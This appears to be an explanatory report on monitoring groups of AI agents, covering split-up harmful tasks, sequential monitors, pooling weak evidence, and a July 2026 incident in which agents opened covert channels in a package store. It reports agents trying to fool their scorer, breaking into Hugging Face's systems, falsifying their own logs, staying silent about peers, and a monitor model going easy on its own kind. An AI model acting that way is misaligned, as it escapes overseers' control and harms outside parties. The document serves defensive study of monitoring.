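Suppose the company runs eight database agents instead of one. The first exports the customer table as a backup, the second compresses old files to save space, and the third uploads a batch of archives to an outside service. Together they have completed route 1, although each took only one ordinary step. If no agent has the whole plan, reading one agent's reasoning or activations may not reveal the leak. The company has to monitor the agents' trajectories as a group, along with the messages between them.

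The rule against unapproved transfers fails if each agent has its own automaton. The first agent's automaton is in the state "records read", but the third agent's is still "clean", so it allows the upload. The company could use one automaton for the whole group, which would require approval for every transfer once any agent had read customer records. But if each agent reads records in 40% of jobs, at least one of the eight will have read them in about 98% of jobs, and people would have to approve nearly every transfer. Labeling the data is more practical. Any file made from customer records carries a label, and the check on the network connection looks for it. Messages need labels too, since one agent could copy the records into a note for another.

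### Who holds the plan

Sometimes only the user knows the plan. A user who wants certain records could ask for an export in one session, an archive in a second and an upload in a third. The agents aren't concealing anything, so the best clue is that all three requests came from the same person.

Agents can also divide a plan among themselves, for instance by leaving notes in a shared folder. The notes may describe the plan more clearly than any action does.

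Harm can also add up when nobody planned it. Suppose eight agents may each send up to 1% of the customer table to a support service each day, and each sends a different 0.5% while fixing a separate fault. Every agent has kept to its limit, but 4% of the table has left the company. Searching for messages between the agents or trying to deter them would not have helped, because they were not working together. A single counter for the whole group would have prevented the loss.

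### Requests that look harmless one at a time

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests how well splitting up a harmful task hides it from safety filters. A language model divided each of 253 harmful tasks into three to nine subtasks, six on average. Three filters then judged every subtask without seeing the others, and each labelled about 97% of them harmless. If a filter had an independent 3% chance of flagging each subtask, it would flag at least one in only 17% of six-part tasks. The researchers designed the tasks to split this way, so the result doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed.

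The obvious remedy is a sequential monitor, which reads each new request together with the earlier ones and judges their combined effect. Chen and colleagues built one in 2025, along with a set of harmful tasks that a model had split up and people had then checked. They found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harm harder to recognise.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless request sequences from that collection into full trajectories. Google's Gemma 4 26B simulated both the agent and its tools. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning that they ranked the harmful trajectory above the harmless one in about 95% of all such pairs. If the scores again followed two bell curves, such a monitor would detect about half of the split tasks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

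The monitors were much worse at timing their alarms. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the user's goal. In one trajectory, the agent decides at message 25 to send a phishing email and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window for a well-timed alarm was 10 messages long in the median split task, and all 17 monitor set-ups were poor at raising an alarm within it.

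All the requests in these tests arrive in one conversation, so the monitor never has to work out which sessions belong together. The task would be harder if a user split the requests between two accounts.

Giving the monitor more text doesn't always help either. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and the one monitor that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs. So the company might do better to give the monitor a few facts from each session, such as which agent exported the customer table and what the file contained, than to pool eight complete transcripts.

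### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose 20% of honest agents copy some customer records to a log, and 40% of agents in a harmful joint plan do so. The behaviour is twice as likely under the joint plan, so by Bayes' rule each agent that shows it doubles the odds. If n agents show it independently,

odds after = odds before × 2ⁿ.

If the prior probability of a joint plan is 0.1% and the evidence from each agent doubles the odds, the evidence from one agent raises the probability to only 0.2%, which is too low to justify even asking the user. The combined evidence from eight agents multiplies the odds by 256 and raises the probability to about 20%, which is high enough to justify halting the work. A company that examined each agent separately would not act on any of the eight.

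This calculation is very sensitive to the assumption of independence. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the agents received a shared instruction, such as a new template that tells them to log full queries. If they did, they would all show the behaviour whether or not there was a joint plan.

| Size of the group, if every agent shows the behaviour | Probability of a joint plan if the agents are independent | Probability with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared instruction |
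|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 0.79% | 0.72% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.84% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.17% |

With eight agents, the probability is lower than with one. Eight honest agents would all log records by coincidence in only about one in 390,000 cases, and eight agents following a joint plan would all do so in only about one in 1,500. A shared instruction is therefore a better explanation than a joint plan, and a far better one than coincidence. The company can usually check for such an instruction. If it reads the agents' instructions and finds nothing about logging, the figure goes back to 20%.

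But agents that run on the same model may behave alike without any shared instruction, because the model tends to produce similar plans. The company could measure this by giving legitimate tasks to groups of agents that cannot communicate, and counting how often all the agents in a group take the same unusual action.

Choosing the group after seeing the behaviour causes a different error. If the company has 40 honest agents, it should expect eight of them to log customer records. A monitor that picked out those eight and multiplied their evidence would report a 20% chance of a joint plan, even though all 40 agents were honest. The monitor also has to count the evidence from the 32 agents that didn't log any records.

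A connection between agents' actions is usually better evidence of a shared plan than a resemblance. If the third agent uploads the same file that the first one exported, a shared habit of logging doesn't explain it. The company can look for connections by tracing files and messages from one agent to the next. It can also look for actions that are useless to the agent taking them, such as packing the customer table into an archive and leaving it in a folder the agent never opens again.

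### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

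The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages by creating folders and using the folder names as messages. The first message on the main board, on the evening of July 8, was a request for help with a task that turned out to be impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, also from August, 22% of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

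Most of the agents were trying to fool the program that scored them. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject those answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. Instead, they looked for information about the scorer. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and on July 11 hundreds turned to breaking into the company's systems.

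An AI system sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Each agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped that somebody would find something useful. Some took on a small part of the work because another agent had assigned it. The attack was a joint plan in that the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, but a monitor that checked what each agent was trying to achieve might have found only a vague wish to help.

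A few agents did much of the organising. During its active periods, one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. It had taken over from an earlier agent with the same task, which handed over its notes because the new agent had a larger budget. After the handover, stopping the earlier agent would not have stopped its project.

By early on July 12, the 11 agents that seemed most important to the attack had all stopped running, and activity then fell sharply. But many other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, so the incident is poor evidence that a company can break up a joint plan by stopping its organisers.

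The board also shows how similarly agents running on the same model can behave. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model. One agent invented a personal mailbox for receiving messages, and about five hours later another had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. A monitor might have mistaken the similarity for coordination.

### When monitoring noticed

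OpenAI had evidence of a message board two weeks before the attack. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Investigators traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The volume of agent activity then took the store offline on July 4. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI says the incident-response leaders did not yet understand why the communication between agents mattered. By the evening of July 8, the agents had set up the new board.

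Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. An alarm on July 19 concerned agents inside OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI did not connect those agents with the attack until July 20, a week after it had ended.

The alarms in June and July did detect something, but OpenAI treated them as problems with one test run and one piece of software. It now plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate an incident. How it measures coordination will matter, because a monitor that only counted messages would have missed a change in one of the training runs that had produced the research model. When OpenAI looked back at that run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication was roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

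Pooling might not have been necessary here, because many agents stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The OpenAI replay described earlier detected the attack from that reasoning. A joint plan by agents that write down less of their reasoning would be harder to detect.

### Whether agents report each other

Agents collude when they help one another against the overseer's wishes, and they can do this by staying silent. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents in the transcripts that had considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

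A company could give its agents a reporting tool and tell them to use it. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance of at least one report would be 99.9%. But if the agents all reason alike, they may all stay silent. The agents in this case varied somewhat. One decided not to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher under false pretences, but neither told a person what was going on.

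The same problem affects an AI monitor. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents they were investigating. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that a change an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

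A company can test a monitor for this kind of leniency by mixing known harmful trajectories into the monitor's work, half from the monitor's own model and half from a different one, and comparing how many from each model it reports. The company would need about 200 trajectories from each model to have a good chance of distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 80% one.

### Identifiers, logs and private channels

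To pool evidence, the company has to know which agent did what. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package store, which made it harder to tell them apart. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to publish cryptographic keys to identify themselves, and they sent 429 signed messages. A company should give each agent its own credential and record who started the agent, which instructions it received and which model it runs on. These records also make it easier to check whether agents share instructions.

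The logs have to be comparable and hard to falsify. The transcripts in the investigation did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command or result from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they could have missed better-hidden ones. A company should therefore also record network traffic and file access from outside the machines its agents control.

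Private channels are difficult to close because agents can use any place where one can write and another can read. Agents had been leaving messages in OpenAI's package store since May, and they found a new method within days of its replacement. The company could give each agent its own copy of the store and route legitimate messages through a tool that logs them. It could also watch for odd uses of shared services. The part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. From a first look, Wijk and colleagues thought that ordinary use accounted for fewer than 5% of the entries that weren't messages. An alarm for folders that match no known package would have taken little effort to set up.

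Recording all this creates a privacy risk. A company that pools its own agents' transcripts may gather customer records from eight separate jobs in one place, and an agent that can read the pooled log has a new way to leak them. It is safer to pool only the facts needed to connect agents, such as a file's fingerprint and the time of a transfer, and to open the full transcripts only after an alarm.

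The drawbacks are greater when a provider tries to link different users' accounts. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. A method that wrongly links one pair in 10 million would produce about 50,000 false links, and investigating them would mean reading many innocent people's conversations together. The provider could reduce false links by linking accounts only when they share something specific, such as a payment card or an uploaded file, although a careful attacker would avoid sharing either.

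Deleting logs quickly protects users but hides slow plans. The first message that OpenAI has found on its agents' boards dates from May 12, 60 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A log kept for only 30 days would no longer have contained that message when the break-in began.
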